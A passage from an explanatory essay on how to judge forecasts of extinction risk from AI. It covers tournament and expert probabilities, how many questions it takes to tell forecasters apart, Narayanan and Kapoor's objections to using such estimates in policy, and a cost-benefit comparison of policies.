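All of this is evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, so it is a reason to raise the first factor in the breakdown, but it is only weak evidence about the second. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. A worried group can forecast well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes respondents whose median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research were mostly right, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. But predicting a benchmark score is a different skill from predicting what an AI system will do with its abilities.

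Waiting for more questions to resolve will not help much in judging forecasts of extinction. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and its experts gave 0.02%, which is 200 times higher. The corresponding probabilities of survival are 99.9999% and 99.98%. Their ratio is only 1.0002, so humanity's survival to 2030 would provide almost no evidence about which group was right.

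Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The outcomes of several such questions could show whether forecasters generally overestimate harm from AI. Extrapolating from those outcomes to an event that kills a tenth of humanity would still be a large step, because that is about 16 million times as many deaths as 50.

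### The dispute over using these estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability does not provide one without the reasoning behind it. Insurers can justify their estimates with records of similar accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. There is no comparable record or established theory for extinction from AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

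A good track record is only weak evidence that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from zero to one, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with the usual logarithmic score.

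Fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones, because most of the luck then cancels out. By the same kind of calculation, about 100,000 questions would be enough, or somewhat more than 1,000 if all of them concerned events with probabilities below 1%. A research group could collect the smaller set, which would show who overestimates the probability of rare events in general, but not whether the same people overestimate this one.

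Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) can signal loyalty to a community. They also argue that scoring rules reward people for choosing the high end of an uncertain range, since a forecaster who gives zero to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. This last argument is weaker, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% does best by reporting the average, about 5%, which is also the right number for weighing costs against benefits.

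The usual reply is that governments cannot avoid guessing. Grace points out that any decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on a guess about its harms, so the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She agrees that the numbers are rough and should prompt further analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay objected that, given the same uncertainty, governments should also check that their policies would be adequate if the risk is high.

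To evaluate a policy, a government needs to know the risk with and without it. For an asteroid, the risk without any response is well defined. But AI companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that, so nobody can say what "no safety measures" would look like. A survey that asks only for the overall risk doesn't estimate how much any particular measure would reduce it.

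How precise a forecast must be depends on the decision. At the value of life that Jones used, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about $34 trillion to Americans alive today. A policy that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $1.3 trillion at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and about $10 trillion at the experts' 3%. Both figures are too high to the extent that the danger comes after today's Americans have died. If the policy cost $100 billion, it would be worthwhile at either estimate, so a government would not have to decide which group to believe. A restriction that cost $3 trillion would be worthwhile only if the experts were right, and we can't tell from their track record whether they are.
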